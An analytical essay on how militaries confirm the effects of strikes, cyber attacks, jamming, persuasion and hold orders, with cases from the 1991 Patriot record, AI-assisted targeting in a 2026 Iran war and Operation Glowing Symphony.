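Damage is easier to confirm in Ukraine than it was in Kosovo. NATO's pilots looked for hidden tanks from about five kilometres up, while a Ukrainian reviewer can watch video of a burning truck filmed from a hundred metres away. But the scheme works because the targets are small and in the open and cheap drones can stay nearby, so it would not have helped at Fordow, where the target was deep underground.

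### AI-assisted assessment in the 2026 Iran war

Software can do part of the first phase. It lines up satellite photographs from before and after an attack, finds each building in the first, and grades the change in the second. Researchers have trained these programs on public collections such as xBD, released in 2019, which contains more than 850,000 buildings with damage grades that people assigned after floods, fires, earthquakes and storms. Bombs leave different marks from those disasters. A penetrating bomb may enter through a hole about a metre wide and wreck the rooms below but leave the roof in place, so that the program grades the building as almost intact.

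It is hard to establish how far US forces used software of this kind against Iran, because public accounts of the war cover Maven's part in finding targets and concentrate on the number of strikes. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 6,000 by the third week, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports. O'Connor puts the total after one month at 13,000. The Bulgarian summary also credits Maven, which includes Anthropic's model Claude, with reducing the job of choosing and ranking targets from several weeks' work for 2,000 analysts to a few hours' work for about 20 people.

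This evidence doesn't provide an accuracy figure for damage assessment or establish that a language model assessed any damage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank in test images 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, with much worse results in snow. The software has since changed, and identifying a tank is a different task from judging whether the tank still works.

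The pace of the strikes matters even without an accuracy figure. After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Suppose there are 400 targets a day and an analyst needs half an hour to assess the physical damage to each. That is 200 hours of work a day, enough for 25 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If assessing functional damage takes another two hours per target, the headquarters needs 100 more analysts. A headquarters that uses AI to choose targets faster without also speeding up or expanding assessment will fall further behind every day.

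Even a perfect system for sorting pictures would not remove the delay, because smoke has to clear and a satellite or drone has to pass overhead before anyone can take the picture. Palantir's chief executive has spoken of cutting the time from detection to destruction from hours to seconds, but the time needed to observe the damage afterward does not shrink in the same way.

A good grade is also less reassuring when there are many strikes. If analysts had graded all 13,000 strikes "confirmed" and were right 95 percent of the time, 650 of those grades would be wrong. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. That is sensible advice, but an analyst with a few minutes per target has little basis for questioning one.

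Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, objects more broadly that forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In the terms of the US method, this would mean that leaders counted first-phase results and assumed third-phase ones. O'Connor's evidence is consistent with this, since nearly nine months after the first strikes Iran was still attacking US forces and the few tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

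### The school in Minab

The grades described so far don't measure whether the target was the right one. A missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 165 people, most of them girls between 7 and 12, according to Money.bg. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. People familiar with the findings said the attackers had used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite photographs show that a barrier had separated the school from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and bright murals covered the school's walls. The inquiry was still open when Money.bg published its account, and later findings may differ.

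If that account is right, almost every check in this chain would have passed. The server accepted the coordinates, the missile flew to them and exploded, and a later photograph would have shown heavy damage to the building on the target list. An analyst could have correctly graded the physical damage "confirmed". The error was in the target list, which described a school as part of a military base.

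Damage assessment can catch such an error only if the analyst compares the building with what it was supposed to be, not just with its earlier photograph. This comes too late for the people inside, but it may protect those in the next building on the same list. There is also little reason to expect AI to prevent the error by itself. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm.

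### Minutes, days or an inspection on the ground

How soon observers can confirm a strike depends mostly on whether the damage is visible from outside and whether a camera was already there. The times in the table assume clear weather and an observer who can reach the area.

| When | Kind of strike | What an observer can confirm | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | A vehicle, gun or small boat in the open, with a second drone overhead | It burned, broke apart or sank | Whether it was a decoy, and whether anyone can repair a vehicle that did not burn |
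| Within minutes | A bridge or mast, with a drone overhead | It fell | Whether traffic or signals found another route |
| Within hours or days | A building, hangar, runway or fuel store that only satellites can photograph | Visible damage, by comparison with an earlier picture | What was inside, and how soon the enemy can repair it |
| Within days or weeks | A radar, power station or refinery | Loss of function, if signals, lights or output stay absent | Whether the owner switched it off on purpose |
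| Only by inspection | A bunker, tunnel or underground factory | The state of the rooms and machines | What the enemy removed before the inspection |
| Only by inspection | People or stores inside a building | Who died, and what the attack destroyed | What the enemy removed, and people who left before anyone counted |

An intercepted conversation or an informer can sometimes reveal the damage to a bunker much earlier. Analysts may grade such a finding "confirmed" if several sources agree, but outsiders then have to trust the grade, as they had to trust Caine's statement that the bombs at Fordow had exploded.

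Confirmation of damage also goes out of date if the enemy can repair the target. A burned-out tank is a permanent loss, but a crew can fill a crater in a runway within hours, so a photograph from Monday showing that aircraft cannot take off is weak evidence that they still can't on Tuesday night. The record of a strike on a repairable target therefore needs the time of the last observation beside the grade.

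A second drone could confirm within minutes that the radar's antenna had fallen. The pilots waiting at 06:00 could reasonably act on that if the receiver was also silent. If the drone showed only smoke, they would have a probable hit at best, and it might take a week of silence to show that the radar had stopped working.

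## Interceptions, nuclear detonations, image collection and vehicle movement

Some military actions are much easier to confirm than a strike on an enemy radar. A satellite that photographs a bridge sends the image back as a file. A truck driving to a depot can carry instruments because it belongs to the side that gave the order. A nuclear explosion gives off light, shock waves and radioactive material that sensors can pick up thousands of kilometres away. A missile interception also produces a strong signal, but it is short and ambiguous. After the 1991 Gulf War, official claims of successful interceptions fell steeply once outsiders looked at the evidence.

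### Image collection

Suppose an agent asks a satellite operator's system for a photograph of a bridge, and the first reply is "collection scheduled". A receipt for that reply is as weak as the strike receipt, because the satellite has not passed overhead yet. If a later call returns the photograph, the receipt's output hash is computed from the very thing the commander wanted, which makes a tool receipt more useful here than for almost any other military task.

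Someone still has to check that it is the right photograph:

- **Place.** The file carries coordinates, but the satellite may have pointed slightly to one side. An analyst can compare the river bends and road junctions with a map, which does not depend on the label.
- **Time.** The system may return last month's picture from its archive. Shadows are a rough check. A 20-metre mast casts a 20-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, and a shadow of about 35 metres when it is at 30 degrees. The sun follows nearly the same path on two dates a year, so a picture from early May could pass for one from early August.
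- **Cloud.** Operators often give cloud cover as a percentage of the whole scene. In a scene of 100 square kilometres, 5 percent cloud is enough to hide a bridge completely, and 90 percent cloud does no harm if there is a gap over the bridge. The tool should report the cloud over the target. Radar satellites see through cloud and at night, but their images are harder to interpret.
- **Authenticity.** A signature made on the satellite protects the file from later changes. A photograph from a second company is a useful check on the first company as well.

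The photograph also has to be sharp enough for its purpose. If each pixel covers three metres, it can show that the bridge is standing but not what kind of vehicle is on it. And if the commander wants to know whether the enemy uses the bridge at night, a perfect photograph taken at noon completes the task but doesn't answer the question.

### Vehicle movement

When a vehicle is ordered to drive to a depot, the effect is its position, which most military vehicles can report by satellite navigation. The report is reliable only if the satellite signals are. Jamming usually makes the receiver lose its position, which an operator will notice. False signals are worse because the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal.

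A second source of navigation can expose a false satellite position. An inertial unit measures the vehicle's acceleration and rotation and calculates its movement from a known starting point. It receives no outside signal, so nobody can mislead it by radio, but its small errors add up. If it can drift by a kilometre an hour, its position could be wrong by about 330 metres after twenty minutes. A satellite position 200 metres from the inertial one would then be within the expected error, but a difference of three kilometres would mean that something has failed or is under attack.

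The comparison can miss a false position if an opponent shifts it slowly enough to stay within the range that the inertial unit's drift would explain. That range grows with every hour of driving, but a wheel counter or a camera that recognises landmarks can narrow it again by resetting the unit.

A friendly radar measures a drone's distance and direction without using the drone's own estimate of its position. But hills and buildings can hide trucks from radar, and an echo alone does not identify the vehicle. Operators must match the echo to the right vehicle, usually with a coded reply from an onboard transponder. If they match it by the position that the vehicle reports, the check is no longer independent.

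Two sources that agree can establish where the vehicle is but, as with the tracked battalion at the river crossing, not whether anyone is still inside it.

### Nuclear detonations

A nuclear explosion in the air produces a distinctive double flash. The fireball brightens, dims for a fraction of a second while the shock wave around it blocks the light, and brightens again. The delay before the second peak is longer for larger explosions, so the yield, or energy released, can be estimated from this delay. GPS satellites and other US satellites carry sensors that detect these flashes. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so small differences in when the flash reaches several satellites show where the explosion took place.

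Satellites cannot detect the flash from an underground explosion. Other sensors can detect these explosions, and most of them also help detect explosions in the air or at sea.

| Sensor | What it detects | What it establishes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite | The double flash | Time, place and approximate yield in the air | Sees nothing underground |
| Seismic station | Waves through the ground | Time, place and approximate yield underground | A small explosion may be chemical |
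| Infrasound station | Very low sound in the air | An explosion in the atmosphere, with a rough location | Wind bends the sound |
| Underwater microphone | Sound in the sea | An explosion in or near the ocean | Says little about one far inland |
| Air sampler | Radioactive gas and dust | That the explosion was nuclear | The material may take days to arrive, or stay trapped in the rock |

The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide sensors at several hundred sites around the world. Seismologists can usually tell a large explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault.

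The yield of an underground explosion is less certain than its place. Seismologists estimate it with a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b come from earlier explosions. A typical value of b is 0.75. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude then changes the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so an estimate of 10 kilotons could mean anything from 4 to 25. The value of a depends on the rock and the depth, which outsiders may not know.

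One type of sensor may not be enough to identify a nuclear explosion, even in the air. In September 1979 a US Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A panel of scientists convened by the White House thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion. Other government scientists thought it was, and the dispute continues.

Locating an explosion does not identify who caused it. If a missile carried the bomb, infrared satellites may have recorded the launch, which points to a country or a submarine's patrol area. A bomb that arrived by ship or truck has no launch to record. Laboratories can analyse the debris to learn whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium and something about its design, but they need samples, time, and known material for comparison. A country that deliberately detonated its own weapon can more easily link the signal to that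 weapon, because it knows when and where to look and hardly anything else could have caused the signal.

### Hitting a missile and destroying its warhead

Air defenders need to judge within seconds whether an interceptor has worked, which they call kill assessment. They use radar to track the incoming missile before the interception and to check afterwards for a sudden loss of speed, a change of path or a cloud of fragments. An infrared sensor measures the flash, whose brightness and duration depend partly on what collided or exploded.

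Both can wrongly count a hit on the missile as the destruction of its warhead. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, and its empty fuel tank is much larger than the warhead. Postol (1992), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described Gulf War video in which a Patriot interceptor apparently homed on a piece of the missile's fuel tank. The warhead emerged from behind the fireball and exploded on the ground about 11 seconds later. A record of that interception as a "hit" would have been accurate even though the warhead survived.

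The Patriot interceptors used in 1991 exploded near their targets and sprayed them with fragments. Patriot units now also have PAC-3 interceptors, which destroy a missile by colliding with it. A collision is less ambiguous than a nearby explosion, but the interceptor still has to hit the right part of the missile.

### The Patriot record of 1991

Iraq fired more than 80 Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia, most of them a version modified for longer range. Television showed Patriot interceptors flying toward the Scuds and bright explosions in the sky, and officials claimed near-perfect success. They later lowered the claimed success rate several times.

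| Claim or finding | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Official statements during the war | Scuds destroyed |
| 96 percent | Testimony to Congress after the war | Scuds destroyed |
| About 70 percent | The Army's Patriot project manager, February 1992 | Warheads destroyed, disabled or diverted from defended areas |
| 25 percent | The Army, April 1992 | Warheads that it had high confidence the Patriot destroyed |
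| About 9 percent | GAO, then named the General Accounting Office, September 1992 | Engagements with strong evidence of a destroyed warhead |

According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded near the target's calculated position. The computer could not confirm a hit, and neither could the glide bomb that sent a "Bomb Hit Indication". The computer would still record a probable kill if the fuze went off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. Fragments spread out as they fly, so at six times the distance, about one thirty-sixth as many would hit an incoming warhead.

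The Patriot's computer also often aimed at the wrong object. Iraq's modified Scuds tended to break up as they fell, and the committee found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots were fired at debris or false targets. An Israeli defence analyst told the committee that on the first day Patriots operated in Israel, their crews reported hits on warheads that went on to explode on the ground.

The Army's second main source was damage on the ground, or the lack of it. In *Operation Desert Storm*, his testimony for GAO, Davis (1992) explained that a draft Army laboratory report assumed a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless somebody found warhead damage. Some units had not looked for any. One engineer did the fieldwork over two visits totaling 24 days. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when workers had often filled the crater and cleared the debris. A photograph in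 the draft, supposedly of a disabled warhead, actually showed a fuel tank. A separate Army spreadsheet listed several cases in which crews reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles.

The Army's definitions made the same assumption easier to miss. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), written for Congress, lists three possible results. In a "warhead kill", the Patriot destroyed the warhead or turned it into a dud. In a "mission kill", it diverted the Scud, with no significant damage in the defended area. "No kill" meant a large explosion on the ground that caused significant damage. A Scud that the Patriot missed and that fell harmlessly in the desert by itself fits none of the three, but an assessor could easily have recorded it as a "mission kill".

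Charles Zraket, a former head of the research organisation MITRE, defended the Patriot before the committee. He said that a Scud's 500 to 600 pounds of explosive would demolish most houses, so a warhead that came down in a city without that kind of destruction had not exploded. This inference is reasonable, but it does not show why the warhead failed. The committee reported that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds.

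Both sides tried to use video, but it could not settle the matter either. Postol reviewed more than 140 tapes and counted 24 clear misses and two or possibly three hits, none of which had destroyed a warhead. Experts consulted for GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) said that television footage could not establish hits or misses. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and the two missiles could move up to 70 metres relative to each other between frames. A single camera also cannot measure how far apart two objects are. Some of Postol's estimated miss distances were several hundred metres, too large for a 70-metre error to explain, but he had calculated them from assumed speeds and an estimated fireball size. According to GAO, Postol generally agreed with its findings.

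The Patriot's radar could have provided better data, but it printed details of an engagement only if an officer pressed a button at the right moment while under attack. Hildreth found such printouts for about 20 percent of the claimed warhead kills, and only one of them showed a Patriot's fuze going off on its target. The rest of the case for the kills depended heavily on what people remembered. Hildreth illustrates the risk of relying on memory with the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Officers later misremembered whether the aircraft had been climbing or descending, and only the ship's radar tapes showed that they were wrong.

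GAO's final report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a warhead kill in about 9 percent of Patriot engagements, but it did not conclude that the Patriot had failed. Strong evidence included, for example, a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, or radar data that showed a Scud slowing sharply amid debris. For another 16 percent the evidence was weaker, such as computer data that showed a close approach and a report of no damage on the ground. The summary is inconsistent about what the 9 percent is a share of, but 9 and 16 add up to the Army's 25 percent, so GAO had probably sorted the Army's best cases into two groups.

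Press reports at the time counted 47 engagements, so 9 percent is about four. The Army itself did not claim high confidence for the remaining three-quarters. The true number of destroyed warheads could be higher than four, or lower if some of the strong cases have another explanation.

The Army lowered its estimates of the Patriot's success but still called the missile "a terrific success story, tactically, psychologically and politically", according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). In April 1992 it maintained that Patriots had hit, though not necessarily destroyed, 40 percent of the Scuds they engaged in Israel and 70 percent in Saudi Arabia. It admitted that it had no scientific proof and said that it had collected its data in a war, not on a test range, which are both fair points. The psychological and political success may also have been real, since people who believed that the Patriots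 worked would have felt safer whether or not the missiles did work. But that effect is separate from the hit rate, which the percentages were supposed to measure.

### Kill assessment in 2025 and 2026

The United States later built sensors specifically to assess interceptions. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense System Space Programs* (2017) describes a network of small infrared sensors on commercial satellites that would observe each interception and report whether it had destroyed its target. The sensors were meant to help commanders decide whether to fire again, according to Inside Defense.

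That decision can save many interceptors. Suppose an interceptor destroys its target 70 percent of the time, and 100 missiles are on their way. Firing two interceptors at each missile uses 200 and lets about nine missiles through. Firing one, checking, and firing again only after a miss uses about 130 for the same result. This works only if there is time for a second shot and the check is correct. If the check mistakes half of all misses for kills, about 20 missiles get through. Relying on the Patriot's "probable kill" to fire this way would have been unsafe, and a Scud falling at roughly two kilometres a second leaves very little time for a second shot anyway. The space sensors were for long-range missiles aimed at the United States, which take much longer to arrive.

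The agency has since given up the project, asking in its fiscal year 2026 budget to cancel the sensors in favour of higher priorities such as Golden Dome, the planned missile shield over the United States, according to Machi, in *MDA Cancels Space-based Kill Assessment in ‘26 Budget Request*. The experiment had first demonstrated its key capabilities, according to HigherGov's summary of the budget documents, *Ballistic Missile Defense System Space Programs*. A smaller budget line for "Post Intercept Assessment" received $1.3 million in fiscal year 2024 and nothing in the next two years, according to the Missile Defense Agency (2025). Other programmes may have taken over some of the work, and radars and general-purpose infrared satellites still observe interceptions.

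*Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that US forces were running short of interceptors by July 2026, while Iran attacked with a mixture of drones and ballistic missiles. Defenders gain more from knowing that the first shot worked when interceptors are scarce.

Public claims about the Patriot's performance in this war differ as widely as they did in 1992. US forces have used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors against Iran, at about $5 million each, according to Lebanon24, an Arabic-language site summarising a column in Responsible Statecraft. The US military maintains that the system has proved important in protecting American and allied sites. Postol estimates that it stopped fewer than 5 percent of the ballistic missiles it engaged. The article gives no data for his estimate, and the fact that he was right to doubt the official figures in 1991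 does not make it correct. Inkstick's *Behind the Persistent Myth of the US Army's Patriot Missiles* (2026) also argues that the system has failed persistently.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has not been able to judge between such claims. Its report for fiscal year 2025, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, credits the Patriot with "some capability" against the missiles that Iran fired at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025. It also says that nobody has yet validated the computer models of interception debris, which testers need to recreate what a radar detects after a hit. The office could not assess the Patriot's performance more generally, including in Ukraine, because it did not have access to the Army's data.

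## Cyber attack, jamming, persuasion and orders to hold

A radar can search the sky for fragments after an interception, but the effects of cyber attacks, jamming and propaganda are harder to confirm. A cyber attack on an enemy's fuel records changes data on the enemy's own computer. Jamming affects what an enemy operator hears, and propaganda affects what an enemy soldier decides. An order to hold fire is harder still to confirm, because the intended result is that nothing happens.

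### Change assessment

Physical damage grades don't suit a target such as a database that has lost half its entries while its computer still runs perfectly. For such targets, the US method, CJCSI 3162.02A, provides a "change assessment". In the 2019 edition, the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (CJCS) described it as the equivalent of a physical damage assessment for force that does no physical damage. Analysts look for a change in the target's condition, behaviour or freedom to act. They record "no change", "changed", "destroyed" or "unknown", and add the same confidence grades as for bomb damage.

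Electronic data have finer categories: manipulated, degraded and disrupted, depending on what happened to the data or how much capacity the system lost. Virtual personas, the identities people use online, have their own definitions. The examples in the table are invented and use the words in their ordinary US military sense for both kinds of target.

| Change | A fuel database | A propagandist's online account |
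|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | It lists fuel at a depot that is empty | Somebody else posts under the propagandist's name |
| Degraded | Half of all searches fail | Posts reach half of their usual readers |
| Disrupted | Nobody can open it until tomorrow | The owner cannot log in for a day |
| Destroyed | No copy exists anywhere | The account has gone for good |

"Destroyed" is a strong claim in either column. An attacker can check that one copy of the database is gone, but cannot rule out other copies. The propagandist can open a new account within minutes, and the readers may find it within a week. Analysts therefore also estimate the recovery time, as they do for bomb damage.

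The 2019 edition contained a matrix for deciding when to assess a cyber attack. It required a damage assessment for a permanent effect but made a separate report optional for a temporary one. Limited staff time is a good reason for such a rule, but a temporary effect may leave little evidence once it ends, so it may be impossible to assess later. The attacker also may not know whether an effect is permanent, because a deletion is permanent only if the enemy has no backup. The 2021 edition no longer contains the matrix.

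### What an attacker can see

Suppose an agent calls a tool that deletes the records an enemy brigade uses to allocate fuel. The tool returns "6,200 records deleted", and the runtime signs a receipt. In one respect this is better evidence than "accepted" from a mission server, because the number comes from the computer under attack. But the enemy controls that computer, which may be a decoy that the brigade's engineers set up to study intruders, and a decoy can report deletions as convincingly as a real database.

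Even if the database is real, the attackers have only seen code run. The brigade's clerks may also keep the fuel figures on paper, so the trucks fill up as usual. A backup from last night may restore the records within an hour. Or the brigade may leave the damaged database online, complain about it over a radio it knows the attackers monitor, and do its real work on another system.

A complaint of that kind is still evidence, but it is weaker the more often the enemy fakes such complaints. Suppose the attackers think there is a 60 percent chance that the brigade has lost the use of its records, and they then intercept a message saying that the fuel system is down. A brigade that had really lost the use of its records would send such a message 70 percent of the time, and a brigade with a working backup would fake one 14 percent of the time. The chance of a real loss rises to 0.42 ÷ (0.42 +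 0.056), or about 88 percent. If a brigade with a working backup knew that somebody was listening and faked the message half the time, the chance would rise only to 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.2), or about 68 percent.

The attack may also cut off the attackers' own view of the target. Code that disables the server also ends their connection to it, much as a bomb's explosion destroys its radio. If they leave the server running, they keep the connection, but the enemy can still use the server.

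The best evidence of the attack's effect is often outside the computer. If the brigade's fuel trucks stand still for two days after the attack, the brigade has probably lost something it needed. But it may instead have run short of fuel or halted to rest, so observers need to know how the trucks moved in the week before the attack.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

US Cyber Command (USCYBERCOM) began Operation Glowing Symphony in November 2016 against the media operations of the Islamic State. The operation is one of the few cyber attacks with published assessments. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, and the news site Motherboard obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials blacked out many passages and nearly all the numbers.

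The command planned from the start to judge whether a force had carried out its task separately from whether it had achieved its objective. A slide in the first briefing, by USCYBERCOM (2016), quotes the US military's definitions of the measures used for each. A measure of performance, used for tasks, is a criterion for assessing friendly actions. A measure of effectiveness, used for objectives, is a criterion for assessing changes in an opponent's behaviour or capability, or in the surroundings. For an attack on a propaganda website, "operators ran the planned code on every server" would be a measure of performance, and "the group publishes fewer videos" would be a measure of effectiveness.

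The briefing used traffic-light colours. Every indicator of performance the command had evaluated was green except one, which was amber, and the briefer said this shortfall had not harmed the mission. The briefer did not present the effectiveness results because staff were still collecting data and "intelligence reflections", meaning signs of the operation in intelligence about the enemy. At that point the command could show that it had done nearly everything it had planned, but not yet whether this had hurt the Islamic State.

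After 30 days, USCYBERCOM reported that coalition forces had executed the operation "according to plan". After 120 days, it still rated the execution green overall, now with two amber indicators. It also judged that the operation had "successfully contested" the Islamic State in the information domain by taking up its time and resources and disrupting its media work. It based this judgment on signals intelligence, other indirect signs and what the operators had seen. No published numbers quantify these effects, and a damaged passage suggests that the group was still distributing material.

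The command was also judging its own work. C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020) reports that, in the same summary, the command described itself as "limited in its ability to challenge ISIS" without policy changes. Its performance indicators could still all be favourable, because they cover only the tasks that it had permission to attempt.

National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force ARES Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018) offers a loose outside check by comparing the documents with research at George Washington University that had found a sizable decline in Islamic State activity. It concluded that this allowed "at least a partial, preliminary judgment" and that the strategy might be at least partially paying off. The caution is reasonable because, in the same months, Iraqi forces and their allies were retaking Mosul from the group and social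 media companies were deleting its supporters' accounts. Either could have reduced the group's output without Cyber Command's help.

The command did two things that other attackers could copy. Before the operation, it briefed the US intelligence agencies on the plan so that they could direct their collection towards its impact. Afterwards, it recommended choosing measures of effectiveness according to what intelligence knows, or is likely to learn, about the enemy's activities. A measure such as "the group's editors are demoralised" has little use if nobody can find out how the editors feel. However, planners who follow this advice may measure whatever is easy to observe, such as the number of posts, and neglect the effect they wanted.

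### Jamming and the enemy's receiver

An engineer can measure a jammer's output with an instrument beside its antenna. But to work, the jamming has to be strong enough at the enemy's receiver compared with the signal the enemy is trying to receive. In open space, either signal arrives with a quarter of the power if it travels twice as far, and a hill in the way can weaken it far more. If the enemy moves two radios closer together, the signal between them gets stronger and the jamming may stop working, but the instrument beside the jammer gives the same reading.

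A tool that controls a jammer could return "transmitted at full power for 40 minutes", and this could be a careful measurement rather than an echo of the command. But it measures the jammer's output, not the effect on the enemy. Analysts have to infer that effect from the enemy's behaviour, and each of the usual signs has other explanations.

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
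|---|---|---|
| Enemy radio traffic stops | The operators cannot hear each other | Radio silence, a switch to cable, or a frequency that nobody is monitoring |
| Operators keep asking for repeats | Messages arrive broken | A faulty radio, an inexperienced operator, or a performance for the listeners |
| Drones crash or turn back | They have lost their control link | Flat batteries, wind, pilot error or a planned return |
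| Traffic moves to another frequency | The old one has become unusable | A routine change |
| The enemy shells the jammer | The jamming is hurting | A powerful transmitter is easy to find |

Timing can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose the operators switch the jammer on at ten randomly chosen moments. If the enemy's traffic stops within seconds each time and returns when the jammer goes off, planned radio silence and a faulty radio are no longer plausible causes. This method resembles physical watermarking. Its drawback is that the enemy can talk during the gaps. It can also mislead the operators if the enemy notices the pattern, moves its important messages to a cable, and then goes quiet on purpose when the jammer is on.

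The owner of a receiver can record the interference it encounters. From 2014 to 2022, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had a civilian mission in Ukraine that monitored a ceasefire in the east, partly with drones. In two weeks of early 2021, its drones encountered interference 33 times, on both sides of the front line, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). UATV (2022) reports 2,386 instances of signal interference for the whole of 2021.

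The mission could be certain that its drones had lost a signal, but it attributed the 33 cases only to "probable jamming". It could not see the jammer's controls, so it could not tell from the interference alone who was transmitting or whether its drone was the intended target. The jammer's crew would have known when and how they transmitted, but might never have learned that an OSCE drone was in range. Confirming an effect of jamming requires combining the two records, which in a war belong to opposing sides.

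### Persuasion and the problem of attribution

JROC (2019), the council that approves the US military's requirements, describes operations in the information environment as a means of changing or maintaining the perceptions and attitudes that drive people's behaviour. Its memorandum identifies gaps in the military's ability to do this and recommends remedies, partly to maintain an understanding of how information affects operations. Understanding those effects is harder than counting messages.

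Suppose an army sends text messages urging the soldiers of an enemy garrison to surrender. "Delivered to 5,000 phones" is a measure of performance, and a signed tool receipt can support it well. The measure of effectiveness is the number of soldiers who surrender. Ten surrendered in the week before the messages and 40 in the week after. The messages may not have caused all 30 additional surrenders, because the garrison also came under heavier shelling and ran out of bread in that second week.

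A comparison helps to separate the causes. Suppose a second garrison nearby suffered the same shelling and hunger but got no messages, and its surrenders rose from ten to 30. Shelling and hunger then seem to account for about 20 of the first garrison's extra surrenders, which leaves ten for the messages. This estimate is weak because luck alone could easily produce a difference of ten. If each soldier decides independently, the chance variation in this comparison is roughly the square root of the sum of all four counts, √(10 + 40 + 10 + 30), or about 9.5. It is probably larger, because soldiers often surrender in groups.

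Choosing at random which garrison receives the messages would make the comparison fairer, because staff otherwise tend to send them where they already expect soldiers to give up. Commanders may dislike leaving a promising garrison alone for an experiment. Soldiers may also forward the messages to friends in the other garrison, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true effect.

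Another method is to include in the messages a telephone number that appears nowhere else. A soldier who calls it has almost certainly seen a message or heard about one, but may have already planned to surrender and used the number because it was convenient. Interviewers can also ask prisoners what changed their minds, but prisoners have a reason to please their captors, and nobody can interview the soldiers who read the message and stayed.

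When persuasion targets one person, such as an enemy general who is meant to keep his reserves in the north, there is no comparison group. The reserves may stay because he believed a false report, because the roads south are blocked, or because he never considered moving them. A satellite can confirm where the reserves are, but only evidence of his reasoning can link their position to the deception, and that evidence, such as an intercepted discussion or a captured order, may take months to appear or never appear.

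Damage assessment offers little help here. In the matrix from its 2019 edition, CJCS marked both the assessment and the report "N/A" for information operations that deny the enemy nothing. The same edition recommends that a "red team", staff who try to think as the enemy does, independently judge how damage is likely to affect the enemy's perceptions. This can correct a headquarters that takes its own success for granted, but a red team forecasts what the enemy will think rather than observing it.

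### Orders to hold and orders to turn back

If an agent orders a battalion to hold its fire and the battalion does not shoot, it may have obeyed, or it may never have received the order and simply had no enemy in sight. The two cases look the same from headquarters, and the receipt is marked "delivered" in both.

Commanders can reduce the danger by choosing what a crew does when it receives no order. During the Cold War, US Strategic Air Command developed a procedure called first "fail safe" and later "positive control". Nuclear bombers could take off on a warning and fly towards their targets, but they had to turn back at a set point short of enemy territory unless they had received a valid order to continue. In the opposite design, the bombers continue unless they receive an order to stop.

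| What happens to the order | The crew needs an order to proceed | The crew needs an order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives | The crew attack, as the commander wants | The crew turn back, as the commander wants |
| The link loses it | The crew turn back, and the commander loses an attack | The crew attack against the commander's wishes |
| Nobody sends one | The crew turn back | The crew attack |
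| An enemy forges it | The crew carry out an attack that nobody ordered | The crew abandon an attack that the commander wants |

Suppose 20 bombers are in the air, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of missing a message. If the crews attack unless recalled, the chance that at least one attacks after a recall is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If they attack only when ordered to, missed messages cause no unwanted attacks, but when the commander does order an attack, an average of 0.4 bombers turn back by mistake. For nuclear weapons in peacetime, requiring an order to attack is clearly the better rule, since one unwanted attack could start a war.

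Under positive control, a headquarters that has sent no order to proceed can also expect every bomber to turn round, even if it hears from none of them. Radar or a position report can then confirm the turn, which makes a recall easier to check than an order to hold fire. The expectation still depends on the crews knowing where they are, following the rule and rejecting any forged order.

Under this design, an enemy who can block the link can prevent the attack. A commander who fears this has a reason to send the order early or let subordinates decide for themselves, and either would remove much of the protection. For a supply convoy or a rescue flight, turning back whenever the radio fails may do more harm than carrying on.

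Ordinary units can use a milder version. Headquarters can give a patrol permission to fire that lapses at 06:00 unless somebody renews it. If the renewal message is lost, the patrol holds its fire after 06:00, whereas a patrol with open-ended permission could keep shooting because it missed a "cease fire" order. The patrol can also report at set hours that it has not fired. These reports do not prove that it held back, but they show that it can still communicate, and headquarters can check first on any patrol that misses one.

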